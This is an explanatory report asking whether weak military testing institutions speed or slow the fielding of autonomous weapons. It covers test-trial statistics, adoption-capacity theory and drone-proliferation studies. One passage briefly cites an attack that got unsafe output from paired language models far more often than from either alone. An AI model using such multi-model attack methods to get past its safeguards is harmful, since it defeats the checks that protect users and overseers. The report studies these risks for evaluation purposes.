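# Do militaries with weak testing institutions field autonomous systems faster or slower?

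## What a testing institution does, and what tests can show about an autonomous weapon

A military's testing institution consists of the offices, rules, ranges, staff and data it uses to learn whether a weapon works. Armed forces test new weapons before they rely on them, or sometimes while they are already using them. In some countries, a permanent office with its own staff and the right to report that a weapon has failed does much of this work. In others, the manufacturer or the buying service runs the trials, or soldiers find the faults in combat. Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further action by a person, are hard for any such institution to test because much of their behavior depends on software that changes often and that even its makers cannot fully explain.

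A military with weak testing seems likely to field these weapons sooner, because tests take time and can end in a refusal. But in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue that cutting tests can also slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon when they haven't been told its limits. They call this the "speed of trust". Both men had directed the Pentagon's operational testing office, so they are defending an institution they ran, and they base the idea on experience, not measurement. The two effects could easily occur together. A strong tester might delay a drone by a year and also be the reason soldiers use it once it arrives.

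### What counts as autonomous

There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the US Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's own definitions are based on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. Under the 2023 wording, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person watches and can override, as long as the weapon would go ahead if the person did nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon may guide itself to its targets, but it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

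Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives several examples of real weapons that are hard to classify as autonomous or not. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission themselves while an operator supervises, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision on each target. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 says a person controls the drone's strikes throughout. But a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating troops with no data link to an operator. The maker disputes that this made it fully autonomous.

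The distinction affects what a tester has to find out. With a semi-autonomous drone, the tester mainly has to find out whether it hits the target the operator picked, including after the radio link drops. With an autonomous one, the tester also has to find out whether it picks targets properly when it may fly over tractors, buses and burnt-out tanks. An order or a software setting can move the same drone from one category to the other, and a clean record in semi-autonomous mode is very weak evidence of how it will perform in autonomous mode.

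### One drone, from contract to front line

A hypothetical small propeller-driven drone carries a warhead, a camera and a recognition program that its maker trained on pictures of armoured vehicles. Troops launch it towards an area, where it searches, picks a vehicle and dives at it. In this example, the military that buys the drone has a full set of testers, organised roughly as in the United States.

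Before any test flight, the buying service's programme office writes into the contract what the drone must do, for example find and hit an armoured vehicle nine times in ten. If the office leaves out night or jamming, the drone can later pass without being tested in either. Because the weapon is autonomous, senior officials also review it against Pentagon policy before development starts and again before fielding, and they can refuse approval.

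Then the manufacturer's engineers fly the drone, crash it and modify it. They can hold a version back, but their firm is paid on delivery. The buying service runs further trials, usually with its own engineers and instruments. All of this is developmental testing, which engineers do during design to find and fix faults. The programme manager can decline to accept the drone, but is also responsible for the schedule. *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) describes programme offices and contractors that lower their cost and schedule risk in ways that raise the risk of the weapon failing in use.

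A new weapon also needs a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state and does not require it to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and a Pentagon directive now requires the review, as *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains. The paper distinguishes this legal review from the autonomy policy review and from testing, but adds that all three draw on the same evidence. That seems right for the imaginary drone, which a lawyer may have the power to stop. Soldiers must be able to direct a weapon at military targets, and the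 lawyer cannot judge whether they can without other people's data on how often the recognition program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

In operational testing, the next stage, ordinary military users try the drone under realistic combat conditions to judge whether it works. In the United States each service has an agency for this, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the agencies' work and reports to Congress. For the largest programmes, US law bars full-rate production until this testing is over. Otherwise the testers influence decisions mostly through their reports, and a damning report makes a purchase hard to defend but does not forbid it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the decision to field usually belongs to someone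 outside the test organisation. That person weighs the results alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

The last people to test the drone are the soldiers who receive it. A company commander cannot cancel the contract but can decide not to use the drones in that company. Test pilots did something similar in a project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. After an AI dogfighting program beat a human pilot in simulation, DARPA moved it into a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the pilots kept switching the program off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation.

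Later the manufacturer sends new software that partly changes the drone, and it isn't settled who should test it then. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, suggested in the same article that units might have their own qualified AI testers, since not every update can go back to a central facility during a war. If a military has none of the stages between the factory and the unit, soldiers find out how the drone performs by using it, and much of the learning in wartime Ukraine happens that way.

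### Four ways to be strong or weak

The path of the drone shows why "strong testing" is a poor description on its own. An institution can be good at some parts of the job and bad at others, and four dimensions matter:

- Capacity is having the ranges, instruments, money and skilled people to run the trials. An honest office without a jammer cannot find out whether jamming defeats the drone.
- Independence means that the testers do not answer to people who would lose from a bad result.
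- Authority to stop runs from a binding veto, through a report that embarrasses, down to advice that officials can ignore.
- Speed of feedback is the time between a fault showing up and the people who can fix it hearing about it in usable form.

In practice, an institution can have some of these without the others. DOT&E is very independent but has limited authority to stop a system from being fielded. A frontline unit may tell the manufacturer within a day that drones are missing their targets, but it has almost no capacity to find out why, because the evidence usually blew up or fell behind enemy lines.

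A testing office is probably most likely to cause delay when it has authority but lacks capacity. If every drone must pass through an office with one range and too few engineers, good designs wait in a queue behind bad ones. Observers may then blame rigorous testing for a delay caused by a staff shortage. Cutting such an office's resources could lengthen the queue unless the government also stops requiring drones to pass through it.

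### Four meanings of "fast"

"Faster" is just as slippery. A claim about the speed of fielding may refer to any of these:

- first use, the date when any unit first operates the weapon in the field, even if that unit is one squad with five drones;
- formal approval, the date when an authorised official signs the weapon off for purchase or use;
- a working fleet, meaning that many units have the weapon and it does what the military bought it to do;
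- the update cycle, the time from a new fault or enemy countermeasure to a changed weapon in soldiers' hands.

Skipping tests almost certainly brings first use forward. The effect on formal approval is less clear, since there are fewer hurdles but also less evidence, and a cautious official may delay a decision when the evidence is thin. The argument about trust concerns the working fleet, where an early start can be lost if users are reluctant. Updates could become faster or slower. A unit that talks directly to the manufacturer can get a fix sooner than any test centre could clear it, but if the fix is bad, the manufacturer may need another week to undo it.

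Some headline numbers measure none of the four. Schmidt and Guertin report that Replicator, a Pentagon effort to buy drones quickly, went from concept to contract award in as little as 110 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months that older processes typically took. That saves time, but a contract is only the start of the path the imaginary drone followed.

### How many flights are enough

Part of the cost of testing is plain arithmetic. Suppose that every test flight either succeeds or fails, that the true chance of success is the same each time, and that no flight affects another. If that chance is R, the probability of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now take a drone that is only just as reliable as the contract demands. If it would manage an unbroken run of n flights with a probability of at most 1 − C, then a tester who sees such a run can claim a reliability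 of at least R with confidence C, because a worse drone would do it even more rarely. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving gives the number of failure-free trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 90% reliability at 90% confidence, the tester needs 22 flights without a failure, because ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) = −2.303 / −0.105 ≈ 21.9. The number of flights rises steeply as the required reliability increases.

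| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 90% | 45 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Each failure raises the number of trials needed further. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify control programs that learn by trial and error, reports that showing 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

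By the same formula, a short demonstration of ten flights without a failure supports a claim of only about 79% reliability at 90% confidence.

Testing can also delay good designs, a drawback its advocates mention less. Suppose the drone is 95% reliable, so that it fails half as often as a 90% requirement allows. Its chance of getting through 22 flights without a failure is only about one in three, so a tester limited to 22 flights will send this good design back about two times out of three. With 52 flights and up to two failures allowed, the tester can make the same claim, and the design's chance of passing rises to about a half. Small test budgets therefore delay good weapons, and more testing capacity can prevent some of these delays. The weapon's price also matters, because a military can afford to expend 299 cheap drones in tests but not 299 large missiles.

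All of this applies only to the conditions in which the tester flew. If the drone must work by day and night, with and without jamming, and over open ground and woodland, there are eight combinations of conditions. Proving each one separately takes 176 flights in total at the modest standard, and 2,392 at 99% reliability with 95% confidence. Testers reduce these totals with designs that cover a few factors at a time, assuming that faults come from a small number of factors acting together. That assumption has a good record in ordinary software, but Richard and colleagues point out that it remains unvalidated for AI agents that work in teams.

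### Why software that learns is harder to test

Traditional safety engineering relies on repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the aviation software standard DO-178C demands deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. An image recogniser that its maker has frozen can meet that demand in a narrow sense, but no two flights give it the same image. Mud, low sun, a net over the turret or a vehicle type missing from the training pictures can each change its answer, and the engineers have no list of the changes that matter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes average accuracy on a benchmark, which measures what a system is capable of, from reliability, which means performing dependably over a stated period under stated conditions. A recogniser that scores 97% on a picture collection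 may owe all its errors to fog, in which case its reliability depends on the weather.

An enemy makes testing harder because the true chance of success, R, is no longer fixed. Once the drone appears at the front, enemy troops study it, hang nets, park decoys and jam its signals, and R falls for reasons that no trial before first use could have included. Shanahan argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI goes stale in wartime without regular updates, and that an adversary can corrupt it until it is worse than having none. That is a strong argument for updating often, but frequent updates make earlier test results weaker evidence about the current system.

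Strictly speaking, each new version needs its own 22 or 299 flights. A maker that releases one update a week would need 1,144 flights a year even at 90% reliability and 90% confidence. Some updates don't need full retesting. Engineers can often show, for example, that a patch to the battery display doesn't affect the recogniser. This is harder with learned software, because small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton observe that testing can take longer than building the next version. A defect found late also forces rework on every version already built on top of it. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development.

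Schmidt and Guertin argue more generally that the Pentagon can now field software-based capabilities faster than anyone can objectively assess them. The US Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. Testers need to check that each such change works and has not broken something else. Shanahan makes a similar comparison with older command software, which the Air Force upgraded in blocks every couple of years, leaving time for several rounds of tests. The evidence for the gap between fielding and testing is mainly the judgement of senior people and of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Nobody in this exchange counts how many updates went out untested, or how many of those went wrong.

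Simulation is the usual answer, and Schmidt and Guertin want much more of it, along with automatic tests on every new release and limited trial releases that units can reverse. But they say it is not ready to replace flying, and give the example of the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter. The programme underestimated the task at first and had to start again. The second attempt succeeded and now sets the standard, but it came into service only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and by then the faults it helped to expose cost more to fix. So a military cannot quickly replace live trials with a simulator, because it needs live trials to find out whether the simulator is accurate.

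Even when conditions stay the same, confidence in such software can be fragile. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how many further faultless runs a cautious assessor of driving software would need to regain 95% confidence after seeing one failure. The answer depends on the assessor's assumptions, and under one of the paper's four theorems no finite number is enough. The simple formula only raises the requirement from 45 trials to 77. The choice of method therefore determines whether a single crash delays a programme by a month or loses it approval.

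### How much confidence current methods justify

The most thorough attempt to say what testers can honestly claim concerns software one level above the drone. Richard and colleagues studied AI agents in military command and control. These programs pursue a goal over many steps, call on other tools and keep a memory. The Pentagon announced one such system, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing. To see what could support such a promise, the researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists.

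They reason in terms of an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that the test evidence applies to the system in service. They conclude that the argument is the weak part for agents. Established methods rest on eight assumptions, and the properties that make agents useful weaken all of them. One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, which the formula for 22 flights requires. An agent's early steps shape its later ones, so small variations build up, and two staffs with the same question may get different plans.

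Another assumption is that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. The paper's example is an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It carries forward its own inferences along with real sightings, without marking which is which. Its behaviour drifts from what the testers saw, but the software keeps the same version number, and nothing triggers a new test.

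Testing the parts of a system separately also doesn't show how the whole will behave. In one experiment the paper cites, an attacker got unsafe output from a pair of language models 43% of the time, though each model alone complied in less than 3% of attempts. That experiment was a deliberate attack on chatbot-style models, not a test of a drone swarm, but it suggests that 22 good flights by single drones are poor evidence about how 20 drones that exchange messages will behave.

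The researchers think testers can support narrower claims: that the system works within a stated mission and setting, that its results vary by no more than a measured amount from run to run, or that a separate program checks its most consequential actions against fixed rules before they go ahead. Nothing in the documents they reviewed supports a broad claim that the whole system will behave well in command.

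The finding has limits. The researchers ran no trials, classified programmes may do better than the public documents suggest, and many of the remedies they discuss are untried in military command. They also exclude conventional machine learning, so the study does not cover the imaginary drone with its frozen recogniser. That drone is easier to test, at least until its maker connects it to an agent that chooses where it searches for targets.

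When a system changes in service, some of the evidence about it can only come after fielding. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials have to keep making. They want test evidence to expire under stated conditions, and they want a named owner for any remaining doubt. Even an independent office cannot work this way if it tests a weapon only once.

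## Adoption-capacity theory and its statistical tests

Adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is the best-known explanation of why some armed forces take up a new way of fighting within a few years and others never manage to. Horowitz argues that a state's response to a military innovation depends mainly on whether it can pay for the innovation and whether it can reorganise itself to use it. The theory doesn't treat testing as a separate factor. Testing could plausibly fit into it in at least three ways, which lead to different answers about whether militaries with weak testing institutions field autonomous weapons sooner.

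### Paying and reorganising

Adoption-capacity theory covers only major innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries organise themselves and plan to fight, so a new machine alone doesn't qualify. The theory starts from the point where states already know about the innovation and have to respond. Lin-Greenberg's MIT lectures, *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024), list the options as copying the innovation, countering it, joining an alliance or staying neutral.

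Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for how much money an innovation requires. He judges it by the unit cost of the hardware and by whether the underlying technology has civilian buyers. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, and armies could then move troops on them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, and very few states can build them.

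Organizational capital, a military's ability to change its structure, training and doctrine, is harder to measure. Horowitz uses three indicators. The first is how broadly a military understands its main job, since a navy that exists to win gun battles between ships will have more trouble adopting aircraft than one that exists to control the sea. The second is how much it experiments, measured partly by its research spending. The third is its age, on the theory that old organizations accumulate rules, committees and senior people whose careers depend on the old way of doing things.

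The two hypotheses have the same form. The more money or the more reorganisation an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads through the world and the less likely any one state is to attempt it. Lin-Greenberg combines them in a grid:

| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Fast spread (chemical weapons) | Medium spread (blitzkrieg, suicide attacks) |
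| High cost | Medium spread (nuclear weapons) | Slow spread (carrier warfare) |

The theory also holds that the first state to adopt an innovation gains power in proportion to how long it remains the only adopter, while latecomers find adoption easier. Rich states do well when an innovation is merely expensive. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, they often struggle when it is organisationally complicated, because their bureaucracies are inflexible.

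### The historical cases

Aircraft carriers probably fit the theory best. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and saw the planes mainly as spotters for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent when Horowitz (2018) retold this history in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Albert Chavez, reviewing the 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, writes that most other countries preferred to threaten carriers with submarines and missiles. The review also notes a gap after the Second World War between the spread of carriers and the spread of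 carrier warfare. For carriers, this gap between first use and a working fleet can last a generation.

Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, and even a crude bomb makes its owner much more powerful. The cost kept most states from acquiring them, though it has fallen as more scientists have gained nuclear experience. A state can also spread the spending over many years, which it cannot do with a battleship. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on an alliance with the United States instead.

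Battleships show the latecomer's advantage. The dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship of the early twentieth century, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany started behind Britain but had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, and it narrowed the gap.

Suicide attacks cost very little but require a group to reorganise a lot, because it has to find people willing to die, train them differently and then lose them. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, describes how al-Qaeda, which had money and volunteers but no experience of such attacks, sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were already established when suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. None adopted it in the following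 years, although the PLO eventually did.

This case also has enough actors for a statistical test. Horowitz analysed 233 terrorist groups, of which 41 adopted suicide attacks, and used a group's age as a proxy for its organizational capital. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) that his result disappears once the research design is corrected. Their follow-up, *Authors’ Response* (2015), explains the main fault. Horowitz calculated age by subtracting the year a group formed from 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counts as 23 years old. The variable therefore measures when a group formed, and later groups had seen many more suicide bombings. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of September 2001.

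Horowitz replied that the prediction had always been about groups founded before and after 1981. He reran the analysis with a control for each group's last year of activity, and without groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli answered that this still can't separate flexible young groups from groups that formed because they wanted to use suicide attacks. They also noted that Horowitz had assumed every group wanted the tactic, so that any group without it must have been unable to adopt it. When they added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, Horowitz's variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly hit fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of motive. That objection seems fair, and Gilli and Gilli concede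 that their measure is imperfect. But their criticism of the age variable holds up even if that measure is rejected.

Both sides accept that organisation affects how weapons spread, but they disagree about whether a convenient number accurately measured organisation. The strength of testing institutions is at least as hard to quantify, so it raises the same problem.

### What the theory implied for AI

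In the 2018 article, Horowitz couldn't place AI directly in the grid because no military had yet used it in a way that counted as a major innovation, and because AI isn't a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the combustion engine, which change many other machines. His forecast depended on where the useful military software would come from.

If military AI came mostly from commercial research, it would spread quickly, and companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. No state would keep a lead in quality for long, so states would compete on numbers and on better ways of using much the same tools. If the important software had no civilian counterpart, as might be true of programs that run a whole battle, copying would be slow and the first movers, probably the United States, China or Russia, would gain more. Cost could slow or speed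 the spread, because training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less and software is easy to copy.

Horowitz expected the organisational demands to be large in both scenarios. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have software sort drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, was more of a threat. The US Navy instead chose to buy the MQ-25, a drone that refuels piloted fighters.

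Horowitz mentions testing only in passing. He says that leading militaries will need trained people who can check the quality and reliability of AI, and that operators will use it only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they already have. Both remarks imply that testing is one of the skills a military needs to adopt AI.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the most industries pulls ahead, even if another country was better at inventing it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain largely by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Germany did better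 than either country in some of the new science, such as chemistry.

Applied to weapons, Ding's argument implies that getting a working autonomous drone to the hundredth unit matters more than getting one to the first. It also suggests that testers can help drones spread as well as veto them, because common standards and shared test results let later units rely on what earlier ones learned. That extension isn't Ding's, and it is limited because a military can also spread a bad drone widely, and may do so faster if nobody is looking for faults.

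### Three predictions about testing

The simplest prediction is that testing slows fielding by acting as a veto point. Chavez's review reports Horowitz's view that organisations with many decision levels and veto points have more trouble changing tactics, and a testing office adds a level. Its staff may also judge a swarm of cheap drones by standards that suit a missile. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect delay. It argues that when private companies hold most of the expertise, a state that controls them tightly through strict rules and monitoring can't make full use of their competence. If testing is mainly a form of control, militaries with weak testing institutions should reach first use and formal approval sooner.

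But unlike most forms of control, testing produces information that the company and the user both need. That leads to a second prediction, based on counting testing as part of organizational capital. Horowitz considers experimentation a sign of an adaptable military, and a test range is a place to experiment. His 2018 article also observes that senior officers' trust in a technology depends partly on whether it behaves predictably and explainably, which testers are best placed to find out. On this view, militaries with strong testing institutions may be no quicker to first use, and may be slower, but they should reach a working fleet sooner. Schmidt and Guertin's "speed of trust" is a version of this idea.

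The remaining possibility is that militaries bypass their testers when they need weapons urgently, so the strength of the testing office makes little difference to how fast they field them. A government may exempt cheap drones from the usual trials, import a weapon that another country has already used in combat, or let units buy their own, as often happens in wartime. Speed would then depend on money, perceived threats and the availability of willing sellers.

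The veto and capital predictions could both be right, because the veto prediction concerns first use and the capital prediction concerns a working fleet. The bypass prediction conflicts with both, at least for weapons that escape testing. It may hold for small drones but fail for large missiles in the same country.

### Racing past the tests

All three predictions take the strength of testing as given and concern its effect on speed. But a military may also weaken its tests because it is in a hurry. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security makes the best-known case for this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He denies that there is an AI arms race in the scholarly sense of abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10% a year by one definition. One estimate put Pentagon research spending on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. But leaders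 who believe they are in a race may hurry anyway, and tests are easy to cut. If several states cut them, all of those states may end up with weapons prone to accidents, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition that can affect the rotors during descent, but flew only 33 of them because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said afterwards that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. This is good evidence that time pressure leads officials to cut tests, but weaker evidence about races, because the deadline concerned the budget and no rival was about to field a similar aircraft.

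Scharre presents the race to the bottom as a risk, and he says that militaries also have strong reasons to want dependable equipment. He also points out that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from concept to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. This complicates any simple ranking of countries as fast or slow, because a slow military can still rush the part of the process that matters for safety.

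If Scharre is right, statistics could easily mislead. A government that fears attack may both buy weapons quickly and test them carelessly. Weak testing would then accompany fast fielding across many countries even if testing caused no delays.

### When a test saves time

A small model with invented numbers helps illustrate when each prediction would hold. It measures the time to a working fleet.

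A military can field a new weapon at once or spend *a* months testing it first. The weapon has a serious fault with probability *q*, and testing finds an existing fault with probability *d*. Repair takes *r* months if testers find the fault before fielding and *s* months if it emerges afterwards, when the factory has already built many copies and units have trained on them.

If the military fields at once, its expected wait for a working fleet is *q* × *s*. If it tests first, it waits *a* months, and then, with probability *q*, it also faces a repair that takes *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *s* months on average. Subtracting one total from the other shows that testing gets there sooner when

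*a* < *d* × *q* × (*s* − *r*).

The left side is the time testing takes. The right side is the repair time saved by finding a fault before fielding, multiplied by the chance that there is a fault and the test catches it. Suppose a missile takes six months to test and has a 60% chance of a serious fault, which takes eight months to repair before fielding or 24 months after. A test that finds every fault saves 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 months on average, more than the six it takes. A test that finds half of them saves only 4.8 months and causes a net delay. For a cheap drone with the same chance of a fault, where the repair takes one month before fielding or two after, a perfect test saves 0.6 months on average.

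| Weapon and test | Average wait if fielded at once | Average wait if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, six-month test that finds every fault | 14.4 months | 10.8 months |
| Missile, six-month test that finds half of faults | 14.4 months | 15.6 months |
| Cheap drone, six-month test that finds every fault | 1.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Cheap drone, two-week test that finds every fault | 1.2 months | about 1.1 months |

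For the cheap drone, fielding first is clearly better than testing first if the test takes six months. The last row is almost a tie, so testing a cheap drone first could make sense, but only if the test were both very quick and very good.

For the missile, the test has to catch at least 62.5% of serious faults to be worth its six months. Whether it can depends on how often a fault makes a flight fail. A fault that makes one flight in ten fail has about a 65% chance of showing up in ten test flights, which is just enough. A fault that makes one flight in a hundred fail has only about a 20% chance of showing up, even in 22 flights. A testing office with a small budget may therefore catch too few faults to justify the time it takes, and the veto prediction would describe it well. If the office fitted more flights into the same six months, the capital prediction would start to hold. When *s*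 and *r* are nearly equal, a test can save almost nothing, and a military loses little by bypassing it.

With the perfect missile test, the military has a working fleet after six months if the missile had no fault and after 14 months if it did. If it fields the missile at once, it has a working fleet immediately 40% of the time and after 24 months the rest of the time. So at any date before month 14, the untested missile is at least as likely to be working as the tested one. A government that expects to fight within the year therefore has a rational case for skipping the test, even though testing is faster on average. Its choice can be explained without assuming panic about an arms race.

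The model treats a faulty weapon as useless until someone repairs it, although a drone that misses half its targets may still be worth having. It also leaves out the people a faulty weapon kills and the trust it destroys, both of which favour testing. Finally, it assumes that every fault is discovered in the field. Some never are, because the evidence is lost behind enemy lines, and in those cases *s* has no upper limit.

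Correcting problems after fielding matters as much as testing beforehand. A military that hears quickly from its units and can get its manufacturers to respond has a low *s*, so it gains less from testing. If complaints take a year to reach an engineer, *s* is high and the military needs testing more. Militaries with such slow feedback probably also have worse testers.

### Who acquires drones

Statistical comparisons of countries have mainly examined which ones acquire drones. Most of these drones have a human pilot on the ground, so the studies apply to autonomous weapons only by analogy. They also mostly record whether or when a country obtained a drone, which is close to first use but is weak evidence of a working fleet.

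*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. It found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but that these threats didn't explain everything. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mix the two systems. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated drones, which is roughly what adoption-capacity theory implies about expensive hardware. This fits the idea that testing capacity helps, but technological capacity includes engineers, factories and universities as well as test ranges.

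In *Who's prone to drone?*, a later study of armed drones from 1994 to 2019, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that the type of government made no significant difference up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. The researchers attribute this to China's entry into the export market. States that seek status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

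In an earlier magazine article, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) described the effect of Chinese sales in more detail. They counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, compared with three that already had them. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them in that period, and nine of the 11 countries that bought from China were non-democratic at the time, according to Majalla's reprint of the article. During the same period, the United States was restricting its own exports under a 1987 missile technology agreement that China had never formally joined.

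The timing of the eightfold difference suggests that it came from a change in supply rather than from autocracies' weaker oversight and presumably weaker testing. Autocracies didn't suddenly loosen their testing in 2011. A seller appeared that would deal with them, and buying let them skip most of the development that testers would otherwise have supervised. This supports the bypass prediction, but only for countries that import.

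Gilli and Gilli put more weight on domestic capacity. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they argue that advanced weapons require laboratories, testing and production facilities, and know-how that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that adopting these weapons also takes organisation and infrastructure. They tested this on three kinds of drone: loitering munitions (which circle over an area before diving at a target), surveillance drones, and combat drones meant to do the work of fighter aircraft. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. This is the only study here that names testing facilities as a condition of fielding, so it lends the capital prediction some support. But it treats those facilities as part of a country's industry and doesn't examine whether the testers are independent.

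Their shorter account, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), reports that a single high-end drone such as the American Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. Human error accounted for 40% of American drone crashes, despite the country's unrivalled experience. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in their judgement, learned to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. This is another gap between first use and a working fleet, here of about three decades.

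Gilli and Gilli concluded that fears about the spread of drones were greatly exaggerated, but as a forecast this has held up poorly for cheaper models. Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (CNAS, 2024) records 633 international transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. Of 84 transfers to African countries, 51 came after the start of 2020. Since 2018 China, Turkey and the United States have made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries, and Turkey made 65% of those sales. Six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Campbell attributes Turkey's success to short delivery times and good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

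Those buyers seem to have accepted a combat record as a substitute for their own trials, or at least as a good reason to hurry them. This may be sensible, because someone else's war tests a weapon in realistic conditions that a small country could never afford to reproduce. But press coverage favours the successes, and a drone that did well against one army's air defences may do badly against another's. The dataset doesn't show whether the buyers' fleets work. It records sales, leases and gifts, so it also misses drones that a country builds for its own forces.

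Non-state groups are a more extreme case, since they have nothing resembling a testing office. According to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 five years earlier. Over the same period, the count of non-state groups with at least one drone attack behind them went from six to 91. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, a study of 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of a drone programme. Iranian sponsorship also helped. These groups probably get their evidence that a weapon works from allies who have used it, much as al-Qaeda learned from Hezbollah. One attack is a very low standard of adoption, but groups can clearly meet it without a testing institution.

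*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers autonomy more directly. It is based on a catalogue of several hundred military systems with autonomous functions such as navigation or finding targets. The catalogue is useful for seeing which systems exist and what they can do, but it doesn't record how long each country took to field them or how well anyone tested them.

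### What could stand in for testing

None of these researchers reports a result for the strength of a country's testing institutions. Any cross-national answer therefore has to rely on a proxy, and each of the obvious proxies has a problem.

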